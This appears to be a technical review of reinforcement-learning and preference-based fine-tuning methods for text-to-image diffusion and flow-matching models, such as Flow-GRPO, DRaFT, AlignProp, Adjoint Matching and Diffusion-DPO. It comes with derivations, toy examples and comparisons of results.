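1. Under the ODE, the density pₜ of noisy images changes only because the velocity carries them along: ∂pₜ/∂t = −∇·(v pₜ).
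2. Random noise of strength σₜ also spreads the images out, which adds the term ½σₜ²∇²pₜ.
3. That term equals ½σₜ²∇·(pₜ∇log pₜ), which has the same form as motion along a velocity. An extra velocity of ½σₜ²∇log pₜ therefore cancels the spreading exactly.
4. Generation runs backward in time. The standard rule for reversing such a process subtracts σₜ²∇log pₜ, which leaves dx = (v − ½σₜ²∇log pₜ) dt + σₜ dw, where dw is the random noise.
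5. The quantity ∇log pₜ points toward more probable images. For the flow-matching models used here, it equals −( x + (1 − t)v ) / t, so the existing network already supplies it.

Substituting gives the sampler that Flow-GRPO uses in training:

dx = [ v + (σₜ² / 2t)( x + (1 − t)v ) ] dt + σₜ dw

During generation, the noise perturbs each image and the extra term moves it back toward probable images. The two samplers' marginals match exactly only if the velocity is exact and the time steps are infinitely small. Liu and colleagues saw no difference between the two samplers' images with 40 steps, but with 10 steps the random sampler produced shifted colours and blurred details.

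Training uses images made with 10 denoising steps, while testing uses 40. The 10-step images are flawed, but they are good enough to tell which of several attempts is better, and they take much less compute to make. This made training more than four times faster with no loss in final reward. Reducing the number to 5 steps brought no consistent further gain.

The amount of noise affects how fast the reward rises. Liu and colleagues set the noise level σₜ to a√(t/(1 − t)) and compared values of a on a task where the model has to write given words on a sign. At 0.1, the model explored too little and improved slowly. It improved much faster at 0.7, the value they chose, and raising a to 1.0 did not help further. With far more noise, the images were so bad that they all scored zero and training failed.

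### Scoring each image against its group

The second half of the name Flow-GRPO stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an algorithm that originated in language-model training. For each prompt, the model generates a group of images, 24 in Flow-GRPO. The advantage of image i is

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards ) / ( standard deviation of the group's rewards )

All of an image's denoising steps receive this same advantage, and training maximizes the clipped objective minus β times the KL penalty. The group average is the baseline, so the method doesn't need DPOK's second network. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.04 for composition and for rendering text in images, and to 0.01 when the reward is PickScore. Their method raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 63% to 95% on GenEval, an automatic test of whether a picture has the right objects, counts, colours and positions.

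Dividing by the standard deviation has a less obvious consequence, as the two groups in this table show.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.224 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 | 0.915 | 0.0112 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

The rewards in the second group differ by only a twentieth as much, but the advantages are identical. The average squared advantage in any group is 1, unless all the rewards tie. Group normalization therefore keeps the advantages just as large when the model's images have become almost equally good, whereas Diffusion-DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the margin grows.

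*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example and argues that this effect encourages reward hacking. If the reward model's typical error is 0.01, that is about 4% of the standard deviation in the table's first group and about 90% in the second. In the second group, the diffusion model would then learn largely from the reward model's errors, at full strength.

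A rule-based reward can stop the push, because ties are common. If all 24 images show the right number of giraffes and the rule gives each a score of 1, every advantage is zero. If only one image is wrong, the push against it is very strong, with an advantage of −4.8 compared with 0.21 for each correct image. A learned reward model almost never gives exact ties, so the push doesn't stop in this way.

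Normalization also weakens the KL penalty. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation shifts the balance between reward and penalty as much as multiplying β by that standard deviation would. With β at 0.04, the effective β is about 0.009 for the first group in the table and 0.00045 for the second. As the rewards for a prompt's images become more alike, the penalty becomes weaker relative to each remaining difference in reward. A nominal β of 0.04 therefore doesn't define a single tilted distribution as the target. Still, the penalty is the only part of the objective that refers to the pretrained model. When Liu and colleagues removed it, scores on the trained tasks barely changed, but image quality or variety suffered.

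### Variants that change the push

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed a similar method, *DanceGRPO*, for both flow-matching and older diffusion models. They used 12 images per prompt, trained on a random 60% of the denoising steps, set ε to 0.0001, and left out the KL penalty by default because they saw little difference without it. When they used several reward models, they normalized each model's scores separately and added the advantages, so that a reward with a wide range couldn't dominate.

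DanceGRPO starts all images in a group from the same noise, so their rewards can differ only because of the noise added during denoising, which is what the policy gradient assigns credit to. If the starting noise differed, some images would score higher because of that noise, which the model doesn't control. Xue and colleagues found that using different starting noise led to instability and reward hacking in video generation.

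Training with DanceGRPO on the HPSv2.1 reward raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's score from 0.239 to 0.365, while DDPO reached 0.297 in the same paper's comparison. DanceGRPO describes earlier methods as normalizing rewards across all prompts, but Black and colleagues' original DDPO normalized them separately for each prompt. If the DDPO run in this comparison used one average for all prompts, it was probably weaker than the original method.

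Sun and colleagues compute the advantage without dividing by the standard deviation, so the push is proportional to the difference from the group's average. They also raise that difference to a power greater than 1, keeping its sign, which makes small differences count disproportionately little. With a power of 2, a difference of 0.3 would count 400 times as much as one of 0.015, instead of 20 times. They normalize over the whole batch of prompts to keep the overall size of updates stable.

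They trained FLUX.1 Dev, a large flow-matching model, with the same rewards under DanceGRPO and their own method. The DanceGRPO version scored 0.54 on GenEval and theirs scored 0.67, close to the untuned model's 0.66. Since GenEval wasn't the training reward, the result suggests that the new weighting avoided damage to composition rather than teaching the model much about it. Sun and colleagues also describe Pref-GRPO, which replaces scores with pairwise preferences so that normalization can't exaggerate tiny differences, and GRPO-Guard, which adjusts the ratios and gradients to make clipping work better.

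Other variants address credit assignment, the problem of deciding which denoising steps deserve credit for a good image. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of work since mid-2025, describes the problem as severe because image rewards often arrive only at the end. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization*, tried to measure it with a model that judges individual steps. They found that 37% of the steps judged better belonged to the image with the lower final reward, and 44% of those judged worse belonged to the image with the higher one. Chance would give 50% in both cases, so the final reward is a weak guide to the quality of any single step. Giving every step the same credit still yields the right gradient on average, before clipping and normalization, but the errors cancel only over many images.

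Luo and colleagues group consecutive steps into chunks and compute one importance ratio per chunk, the geometric mean of the steps' ratios. Clipping then applies to the chunk, so a single step can change by more than ε if its neighbours change by less. The gains on general tests were modest. Their method raised FLUX.1 Dev's GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.69, while DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO each raised it to 0.67.

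*MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) adds noise only within a short window of sampling steps, follows the deterministic ODE elsewhere, and trains only on the steps in the window. Because the images in a group share their starting noise, they are identical until the window begins, and any difference in reward comes from the noise added inside it. During training, the window moves from the noisiest steps, which determine the layout, toward those that determine fine detail. On FLUX.1 Dev, MixGRPO raised ImageReward from 1.088 to 1.629, compared with 1.436 for DanceGRPO, and took nearly 50% less training time than DanceGRPO.

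MixGRPO's formulas leave some doubt about what restrains the model over a long run. The general objective contains a KL penalty toward the reference model, but the detailed training formula measures the divergence from the model that generated the latest batch. Like clipping, this second form of the penalty discourages large single steps, but it does not limit total drift from the reference model because its point of comparison moves with the model being trained.

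## What changes when the reward's gradient is passed back through the image?

Policy gradients use only the score of each image. But most image rewards come from neural networks, so we can also compute the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel. Reward backpropagation carries this gradient from the pixels back to the generator's weights.

If the sampler adds no noise after the start, the finished image x₀ depends only on the prompt, the starting noise and the weights θ. The chain rule then gives

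∇_θ r(c, x₀) = (∂x₀/∂θ)ᵀ ∇ₓ r(c, x₀)

The first factor describes how each pixel depends on the weights, which act at every denoising step. The last factor is the reward's gradient with respect to the pixels. A sampler that adds noise also works, as long as the program holds the noise draws fixed while it differentiates.

Passing the reward's gradient back through the image can make gradient estimates less noisy. Suppose a model outputs a single number x instead of an image. The reference model draws x from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the reward r is x itself, and training can change only the mean m. Each sample is x = m + z, where z is random noise. Backpropagation gives the exact gradient, dr/dm = 1, for every sample. A policy gradient with the average reward as its baseline gives z², which averages 1 but has a standard deviation of 1.4. The policy gradient's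 error grows with the size of the output. If the model produces 10,000 independent numbers and the reward is the first of them, the true gradient has length 1, but the error in a policy-gradient estimate from one sample has a typical length of about 100.

Passing the reward's gradient back through the image saves a lot of training time. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared their method, AlignProp, with DDPO on the same four GPUs. AlignProp reached a given HPSv2 score in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours.

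The reward has to be differentiable, which rules out a simple count of objects or a person's thumbs-up. Researchers can sometimes build a differentiable version of a reward that isn't. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) did this with JPEG compression, rewarding images that changed little when compressed.

The gradient also points toward whatever raises the network's score, even if people would see no improvement. In another experiment, Clark and colleagues prompted for animals such as a mouse and rewarded images that a classifier labelled as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but gained cat-like textures.

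### Where each method cuts the chain

Passing the gradient through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, because the program needs the intermediate results of each step. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that 50 steps of Stable Diffusion would need about 1 terabyte of GPU memory, even with one image at a time. Two standard techniques reduce this to about 15 gigabytes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, so training adjusts about 800,000 numbers instead of 800 million. Gradient checkpointing stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others as needed.

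Even with enough memory, it is hard to train through the full chain. The gradient passes backward through 50 applications of the network, and if each one enlarges it a little, it can become enormous. Most methods therefore treat the noisy image at some step as a constant and differentiate only what comes after it.

The earliest of these methods is ReFL (reward feedback learning), which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, introduced together with the reward model of that name. They found that a model's guess at the finished image becomes good enough to score after about 30 of 40 denoising steps. ReFL makes use of this as follows:

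1. Denoise without tracking gradients until a randomly chosen step among the last ten.
2. Predict the clean image from there in one jump, x̂₀ = ( xₜ − √(1 − aₜ²) ε_θ(xₜ, t, c) ) / aₜ.
3. Score the prediction and pass the gradient back through that jump only.

Xu and colleagues report that the random choice matters because training was very unstable when they used only the last step. They also used half of each batch for the ordinary denoising loss on dataset images, to slow overfitting. The original ReFL therefore has an anchor, although it is not a KL penalty.

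DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning), from Clark and colleagues, always runs the sampler to the end and scores the finished image. The basic version passes the gradient back through all 50 steps, while DRaFT-K passes it back through only the last K. The table gives HPSv2 scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4 after 10,000 updates with each version.

| Steps that the gradient passes through | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
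| None (untuned model) | 0.270 |
| All 50 | 0.303 |
| Last 30 | 0.312 |
| Last 10 | 0.343 |
| Last 5 | 0.350 |
| Last 1 | 0.347 |
| Last 1, low-variance form | 0.354 |

The low-variance form, DRaFT-LV, computes several gradients from each generated image and adds them up. For each gradient, it adds a little fresh noise to the finished image, removes it with one denoising step and scores the result. With two gradients per image, training was about twice as efficient as with DRaFT-1, and each update took about 10% more computation.

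Clark and colleagues attribute the poor results of long chains to exploding gradients. Limiting the gradient's length helped, but long chains still did worse than short ones. The short chain's gradient is nearly at right angles to the gradient through more than 30 steps, so it doesn't closely approximate the full gradient. DRaFT-1 still changes more than the image's final details, because every denoising step uses the same weights. When Clark and colleagues switched on the trained LoRA weights for only part of the sampling, the images changed substantially only if the weights were active for at least 10 to 20 steps.

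For each update, AlignProp passes the gradient back through the last K denoising steps, with K drawn at random between 0 and 50. When the gradient passed through every step, Prabhudesai and colleagues saw the model collapse within two epochs and produce the same image for every prompt. Using a small, fixed K avoids this collapse but ignores the early steps, which determine what the picture contains. A random K sometimes includes them. *Text2Stereo* (2025), which adapts Stable Diffusion to generate stereo images, uses the same method.

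The evidence conflicts on which cut works best. In AlignProp's tests, K = 1 gave the lowest average reward (2.91), K = 10 gave 3.14, and the random cut gave 3.30. In DRaFT's tests, short chains did best, and training on the last step alone was stable, contrary to what Xu and colleagues had found. The papers differ in learning rate and training length, among other things, so they don't establish one best K.

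*Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* introduces DRTune, which stops the gradient at the input of the denoising network. Each step computes the next image from the current image and the network's prediction. The gradient still travels back through the current image, but it no longer passes through the network at every step along the way. Training can therefore reach early steps without multiplying 50 network derivatives together.

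### Early stopping as the main restraint

DRaFT and AlignProp maximize the reward with no KL term by default. In the one-number example, the expected reward equals the mean, m, so its gradient is always 1. With a step size of 0.01, the mean rises without limit, reaching 1 after 100 updates, 4 after 400 and 10 after 1,000.

With a KL penalty, the mean stops at a finite value. The divergence of N(m, 1) from N(0, 1) is m²/2, so the objective becomes m − βm²/2, which is largest at m = 1/β. The formula for the tilted distribution gives the same answer, since multiplying exp(−x²/2) by exp(x/β) and completing the square gives N(1/β, 1). Its divergence from the reference model is 1/(2β²). With β = 1, the mean is 1 and the divergence is 0.5 nats. With β = 0.25, the mean is 4 and the divergence is 8 nats. In both cases the gain is the largest possible for a divergence of K, which is √(2K) here.

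A fixed dataset sets a different limit. Among 1,000 samples from N(0, 1), the largest is typically near 3.2. If training fits the mean to these samples with positive weights, the fitted mean is their weighted average, which can't exceed the largest sample. It therefore can't reach the tilted mean of 4, however strongly the weights favour high rewards.

Without an anchor, developers can limit the change by early stopping, or ending the run before the reward peaks. In the example, stopping after 400 updates gives exactly the tilted distribution for β = 0.25, because the model can move in only one direction. An image generator can raise its score in many ways, and a short run mostly makes the changes that the gradient produces fastest. A KL penalty instead discourages changes that lead to images the reference model would rarely make, so a run that stops early may not match the tilted distribution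 for any β.

The right moment to stop training can come very early. In one comparison, Prabhudesai and colleagues saw ReFL over-optimize after 14 updates, while the usual Diffusion-DPO run has 2,000. They stopped AlignProp at the seventh epoch when the reward was an aesthetic score. The aesthetic model doesn't use the prompt, so longer training could raise the score while the images stopped matching their prompts.

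Clark and colleagues compared early stopping, a KL penalty and scaling down the LoRA weights as ways to limit overfitting. They trained on HPSv2 and checked the results with PickScore, a reward the model had not trained on. Scaling down the weights worked best, but their KL penalty covered only the last denoising step, so a penalty on the whole chain might have done better. In the one-number example, scaling the learned change by half would halve the mean, as doubling β would. Scaling also lets developers try many strengths after a single run, while each KL coefficient needs its own run.

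### Adjoint Matching and the tilted distribution

Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, use the reward's gradient to train toward the tilted distribution. They treat fine-tuning as a problem in stochastic optimal control, the theory of steering a random process at the lowest cost. In their notation, time runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished image), the reverse of Flow-GRPO's. The reference model's sampler follows dx = b dt + σₜ dw, where b is its drift and dw is random noise. The tuned model adds a control u to the drift:

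dx = (b + σₜu) dt + σₜ dw

Training looks for the control that maximizes

E[ r(c, x₁) − β ∫ ½‖u‖² dt ]

The expected value of the integral equals the KL divergence between the two samplers' distributions over whole paths from the same starting noise. DPOK penalizes the same kind of divergence at each step.

Keeping the distribution of starting noise fixed creates a bias. The control can change where a path leads, but it can't make starting noise that tends to lead to high reward more common. The best control therefore tilts the distribution separately for each starting noise, and the combined results generally don't match the tilted distribution.

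In the one-number example, the size of the bias depends on the correlation ρ between the reference model's starting noise and its finished sample. The best control gives a mean of (1 − ρ²)/β instead of the correct 1/β. With β = 0.25, the mean is 4 when ρ = 0 but only about 2 when ρ = 0.71. If the starting noise fully determines the result, as in the usual flow-matching sampler, the mean stays at 0 and training has no effect.

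The remedy is a "memoryless" noise schedule, which adds so much noise early in sampling that the finished image no longer depends on the starting noise. For the most common kind of flow-matching model, the schedule is

σₜ² = 2(1 − t)/t

The noise is infinitely strong at the start and fades to zero at the end, so in practice the program shifts the formula slightly to avoid dividing by zero. DDPM, the original random sampler for diffusion models, is already memoryless. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only the memoryless schedule lets developers switch to another sampler after training and still get the tilted distribution. This guarantee doesn't cover Flow-GRPO, which switches to a deterministic sampler for testing but trains with noise that has the same form and, at its chosen setting, only half the strength.

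Adjoint Matching finds the control by regression. One update has four steps:

1. Generate images with the current model and the memoryless noise, and keep the noisy images along the way.
2. Compute the reward's gradient at each finished image and divide it by β. Call the result g₁.
3. Carry g backward through the steps of the frozen reference model: gₜ₋ₕ = gₜ + h (∇b)ᵀ gₜ, where h is the length of a step.
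4. Train the tuned model's velocity, by squared error, toward the target v_ref + ½σₜ²gₜ.

The method is named after the adjoint state, which is the control theory term for g, up to its sign. A complete derivative would also pass through the control, but the extra terms average to zero at the optimum. Leaving them out saves computation and can make training less noisy.

In the one-number example, the target in step 4 is v_ref + (1 − t) / ( β(t² + (1 − t)²) ), which is exactly the velocity of a flow-matching model that generates N(1/β, 1). Once the tuned model matches this target, the updates are zero on average. DRaFT-1 has no such target, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that it must rely on early stopping. Both methods use the reward's gradient, so DRaFT's lack of an anchor comes from its design rather than from backpropagation.

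In their experiments on a text-to-image model, a heavier weight on the reward generally gave higher preference scores and less variety, as the theory predicts. But they used extreme weights, multiplying ImageReward by up to 12,500, which corresponds to a β of 0.00008. A model that had reached the tilted distribution for that β would have almost no variety left for a given prompt, but the tuned models still had a good deal. As with DPOK, training presumably ended well short of the tilted distribution.

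### A deterministic version

The very strong noise at the start of the memoryless schedule slows training. *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching* (Guo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the deterministic sampler and adds the control u directly to the velocity, dx = (v_ref + u) dt. The anchor is now a penalty on the size of u instead of a KL divergence, and Guo, Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't produce exactly the tilted distribution.

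In the one-number example, a penalty of ½βu² gives a mean of π/(2β), or about 1.57/β. With β = 0.25, the mean is 6.3 instead of 4, and the divergence is about 20 nats instead of 8. The same β therefore allows a much larger change than in the original method, though the change is still finite.

Guo and colleagues also apply the control only in the last few denoising steps. On FLUX.2-Klein, a generator with 4 billion parameters, training only the last step cut the time per update from 345 to 32 seconds. Their theory gives limited support for this choice, because in their simplest model the best control is strongest in the second half of sampling only if the starting noise is more spread out than the data. If the two are equally spread out, the control peaks exactly halfway.

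They also tried penalties that rise faster than the square of the control u. With a quadratic penalty, the best control is proportional to the gradient passed back. With a fourth-power penalty, it grows only as the cube root of that gradient, so a gradient eight times as large only doubles the control, which evens out the changes across steps.

The table compares two methods that have no anchor with versions that train only the last step. All used HPSv2 as the reward. Coverage measures how much of the untuned model's range of images the tuned model still produces.

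| Method | HPSv2 score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.290 | – |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.458 | 0.080 |
| ReFL | 0.466 | 0.047 |
| Deterministic, quadratic cost | 0.413 | 0.376 |
| Deterministic, sixth-power cost | 0.470 | 0.139 |

The quadratic version kept the most coverage but also gained the least reward, so training may just have changed the model less. The sixth-power version is a fairer comparison with ReFL. It scored slightly higher and kept about three times as much coverage, although it too lost most of the original coverage.

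## Is learning from fixed preferences only reweighted imitation?

Reweighted imitation means training on a set of example images with the denoising loss, giving some images more weight than others. Fine-tuning on the winners of preference pairs fits this definition. Diffusion-DPO also applies the denoising loss to fixed images, but it isn't reweighted imitation because it gives the losers negative weights, and an image can't appear in a set of examples a negative number of times. A weighted denoising loss is also not unique to offline training, because the policy gradient in DDPO, an online method, has the same form.

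### Training with non-negative weights

The simplest way to use preference pairs is to discard the losers and continue pretraining on the winners, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning. Suppose both images in a pair come from the same source, with distribution q for the prompt. The winners then follow

p_win(x) = q(x) · 2 · P(x beats a random image from q)

The weight on each image lies between 0 and 2, so an image type that always wins can at most double its share. If the labels are perfectly consistent, the winners' distribution is only about 0.19 nats from q, and noisy labels bring it closer.

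This limits the distance from the source of the images, which may not be the model in training. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the images in Pick-a-Pic v2 came from a beta version of SDXL and from Dreamlike, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Tuning the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the winners teaches it to imitate these other generators. In the paper's tests, this raised its average ImageReward on Pick-a-Pic prompts from −0.15 to 0.50, while the published Diffusion-DPO model reached 0.08. Fine-tuning on winners also scored higher than Diffusion-DPO on the other four automatic metrics. When the examples are good, imitation can therefore change a model's scores more than Diffusion-DPO does.

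Reward-weighted regression uses a score instead of a choice. The program generates images, scores them, and trains on them with the denoising loss, multiplying each image's loss by

w(x) = exp( r(c, x)/β )

Black and colleagues also describe a simpler version that gives a weight of 1 to images with rewards above a threshold and 0 to the rest, which amounts to filtering the data. Both versions can run once, on images from the pretrained model, or repeatedly, on images from the latest model.

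In the ideal case, a single round reaches the target of KL-penalized reinforcement learning. Yang, Ryu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Diffusion Controller* that the weighted loss on the pretrained model's images has the same minimizer as the ordinary denoising loss on images from the tilted distribution. For one prompt, averaging exp(r/β) times the loss over the pretrained model's images gives Z times the average loss over the tilted distribution's images. Z is the tilted distribution's normalizing constant and doesn't depend on the network being trained, so the same network minimizes both. Z varies across prompts, so some have more influence, but this matters only if the network can't fit them all.

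Black and colleagues are more sceptical because the theory of reward-weighted regression assumes an exact log-likelihood, whereas the denoising loss is only a bound on it. They conclude that the method optimizes the reward very approximately. The two views are compatible because Yang and colleagues' theorem concerns a network that has reached the minimum with unlimited data, while real training stops earlier and uses a finite number of images.

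The number of images matters a great deal when β is small. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of how many equally weighted examples a weighted dataset is equivalent to. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, then 1,000 images are equivalent to about 368 at β = 1 and about 18 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.25, a few of the highest-scoring images carry nearly all the weight, so the model is still learning by imitation, but from very few images.

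### Readings of Diffusion-DPO as imitation

Diffusion-DPO resembles reweighted imitation in that it trains on fixed images, and each update is a denoising update with a positive weight on the winner and an equal negative weight on the loser. Some researchers have made the resemblance more precise.

*Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (Wu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) derives a related loss and splits it into two parts. The first is the denoising error on good example images, which the paper labels "Same as SFT" (supervised fine-tuning). The second pushes the network's predictions away from those of a recent copy of itself, on images that the copy generated. Diffusion-DPO has much the same structure, with the dataset's losers in place of the model's own images. Wu and colleagues clip their loss once the good examples are far enough ahead,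 while Diffusion-DPO's sigmoid weakens the push gradually.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) reduces DPO on fixed data, for language models, to a form like supervised fine-tuning. In ordinary fine-tuning, the error signal at the network's output is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. DPO multiplies this signal by the same kind of shrinking weight that Diffusion-DPO uses, and reverses the signal's sign for the rejected answer. Ren therefore describes DPO as giving each answer an adaptive learning rate, which is negative for rejected answers.

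Li and colleagues connect Diffusion-DPO to the KL divergence that pretraining minimizes. They generalize the method from pairs to many images per prompt, all generated by the reference model, and show that its gradient then equals the gradient of

KL( p̂* ‖ p̂_θ ), with p̂* ∝ p_ref · exp(r) and p̂_θ ∝ p_θ^β · p_ref^(1−β)

Each p is a distribution over whole denoising chains. The two distributions match if and only if p_θ is proportional to p_ref · exp(r/β), the tilted distribution.

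One can see why the result holds by starting from a group of K images from the reference model:

1. Give each image a target share of exp(r), divided by the total for the group.
2. Give it a predicted share in the same way, using the implicit reward instead of r.
3. Train the predicted shares to match the target shares with the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for predicting probabilities. With two images and a recorded winner in place of the target shares, this is the DPO loss.
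4. As K grows, the reference model's images, weighted by exp(r), stand in for samples from p̂*. The cross-entropy then differs from KL(p̂* ‖ p̂_θ) only by a constant.

The target distribution comes first in this divergence, KL(p* ‖ p_θ), as the data distribution does in pretraining. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the divergence in the opposite order, KL(p_θ ‖ p*). On this reading, Diffusion-DPO imitates samples from the tilted distribution p*, even though nobody has such samples.

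With the target first, a network that can't fit it exactly spreads its probability widely, which Li and colleagues argue makes Diffusion-DPO's images blurry or diluted. Their method, DMPO, reverses the order to concentrate on the most preferred images. Against each of the other tuned models, DMPO's images scored higher on PickScore in at least 64.6% of comparisons, and people also preferred them.

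But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the order. Li and colleagues trained DMPO with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the usual rate for Diffusion-DPO, and compared it with a published Diffusion-DPO model, so some of the gain may come from stronger optimization. DMPO also smooths the labels, so its loss is lowest at a finite logit of about 4.6, while Diffusion-DPO's loss keeps falling as the logit grows when each pair has a single label.

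The theorem's conditions are also far from ordinary training. Pick-a-Pic has about 14 pairs per prompt, each labeled with a single choice instead of a full set of rewards, and its images came from other generators. Diffusion-DPO optimizes an upper bound on the whole-chain loss, using single denoising steps, instead of the loss itself. In the toy experiment by Jiang and colleagues, long training made the model collapse onto a few clusters instead of spreading too widely. The theorem describes what the method would do with much richer data, so it is a poor guide to how extended training on single labels fails.

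### What negative weights do

In reward-weighted regression, the weighted dataset is fixed before each round of training, whereas in Diffusion-DPO the weights depend on the current model and change as it learns. This alone wouldn't rule out imitation, since a teacher can also choose new examples as a student improves. A more serious problem is that the two weights in each pair have opposite signs and add up to zero, so the dataset has a total weight of zero and doesn't define a distribution to copy.

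Ren shows what a negative weight does in a simplified language model, where training adjusts only the last layer. The table compares two ways of discouraging answer D. The last row shows a single negative update with a step size of 1.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% |
| Imitating the same answers without D | 60.6% | 30.3% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Negative update on D | 68.3% | 25.3% | 6.2% | 0.2% |

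Leaving D out of the examples frees one percentage point, which the other answers share in proportion to their existing probabilities. The negative update takes only 0.8 points from D, but A gains 8.3 points, mostly from B and C, even though the training data contained no information about any of the three. Ren calls this the squeezing effect, in which probability goes mainly to the answer that was already the most likely. This could explain the concentration that *Gradient-Gated DPO* measured in a small language model.

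Image generators predict noise instead of choosing from a list, so this result doesn't carry over directly, but negative weights also change what the denoising loss asks for. Take a noisy image that could equally well have come from the winner or the loser. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the noise be a single number, which is 1 if the image came from the winner and 0 if it came from the loser. With a weight of 1 on the winner and w on the loser, the loss for a prediction e is

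(e − 1)² + w e²

For w above −1, the best prediction is 1/(1 + w).

| Loser's weight w | Best prediction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 2 |
| −0.9 | 10 |
| −1 | None, because the loss falls forever as e grows |

With non-negative weights, the best prediction lies between the two values the examples support. A negative weight can push it outside that range, toward noise that neither image contained. Diffusion-DPO gives the two images equal and opposite weights, as in the last row, so this part of the loss has no minimum. Training slows down only because the sigmoid shrinks both weights as the margin grows. When the images have little noise, the winner and loser rarely produce the same noisy image, so the loser's term keeps falling as the error on the loser grows, without limit.

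Some preference methods keep more of the imitation than others. Liu and colleagues describe ORPO, a language-model method that combines ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers with a preference term. The methods in the second section that shrink the loser's gradient, or penalize the model for getting worse on winners, serve a similar purpose. All of them restore some of plain imitation's guarantee that training makes the examples more likely.

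A weaker objection to calling Diffusion-DPO imitation is that it has the same ideal solution as reinforcement learning. One ideal round of reward-weighted regression, which is clearly imitation, also reaches that solution, the tilted distribution. Methods with the same target can still differ in how they reach it and how they behave where they lack data.

### Policy gradients are weighted denoising too

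DDPO's update resembles a weighted denoising loss on the model's own sampling chains. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proves that DDPO's gradient is the gradient of an ordinary denoising loss on the model's finished images, with each image weighted by its advantage.

Their theorem uses the score, which here means the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy image with respect to its pixels. A network that predicts noise also predicts the score, because the two differ only by a factor that depends on the step. Write s_θ for the predicted score, A for the advantage and Jₜ for the part of DDPO's objective that concerns step t. At the current model, before any update on the new batch,

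∇Jₜ = −αₜ ∇ E[ A(x₀, c) · ‖s_θ(xₜ, t, c) − ∇log p(xₜ | x₀)‖² ]

The number αₜ is positive and depends only on the step. The average runs over images x₀ that the current model generates and over noisy copies xₜ of them. The squared error is the denoising loss up to another factor for each step. DDPO therefore lowers the denoising error on images with a positive advantage and raises it on images with a negative one. The proof goes as follows:

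1. At the current model, every importance ratio is 1, and its gradient equals the gradient of log p_θ(xₛ | xₜ), where xₛ is the slightly cleaner image that follows xₜ. DDPO's gradient at this step is the average of A times that gradient.
2. The log-probability of a denoising step is a negative squared error plus a constant. After rearranging, it becomes the error in predicting ∇log p(xₜ | xₛ), which is a denoising loss with the partly noisy image xₛ as the target instead of the finished image.
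3. An exact sampler reverses the noising process. The images x₀, xₛ and xₜ from a denoising run therefore have the same joint distribution as a finished image and two noisy copies made by adding noise in stages. One can generate x₀ first and add the noise afterward.
4. Hold x₀ fixed, so that the advantage is a constant. For a given xₜ, the average of the noisy target over all possible xₛ equals the clean target, ∇log p(xₜ | x₀). The gradient of a squared error depends on the target only through its average, so the clean target can replace the noisy one.
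5. Add up the steps.

Xue and colleagues' result is idealized in several ways. It concerns averages over unlimited samples and ignores the error from finite denoising steps. Step 3 holds exactly only if the network is the best possible denoiser for its own images. The proof assumes a sampler that adds as much noise as the noising process requires, whereas Flow-GRPO adds only half as much at its chosen setting. The equality also holds only for the model that generated the batch. After the first update, the importance ratios and clipping treat the samples differently from a plain weighted loss.

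The two losses have the same average gradient, but the noisy target adds variance, and it adds more as the steps become smaller. By Xue and colleagues' formula, the added variance halfway through denoising is 3.2 for each number in the image with ten equal steps, and about 23 with fifty. The clean target's own variance there is at most 4 on average. To test the effect without any reward, Xue and colleagues trained models from scratch on two standard sets of small images. With the same network and settings, models with the noisy target took much longer to reach a given quality.

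Their method, advantage weighted matching (AWM), uses the clean target directly. It generates a group of images per prompt, computes their advantages, adds fresh noise to the finished images and trains on them with the advantage-weighted denoising loss. They make one update with each batch, which is the case closest to the theorem. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, AWM matched Flow-GRPO's GenEval score of 0.95 in about a sixteenth of the GPU time and later reached 0.985. The two methods also used different samplers and settings, so lower variance may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result shows that a weighted denoising loss can optimize a reward at least as strongly as a policy gradient written in terms of denoising steps.

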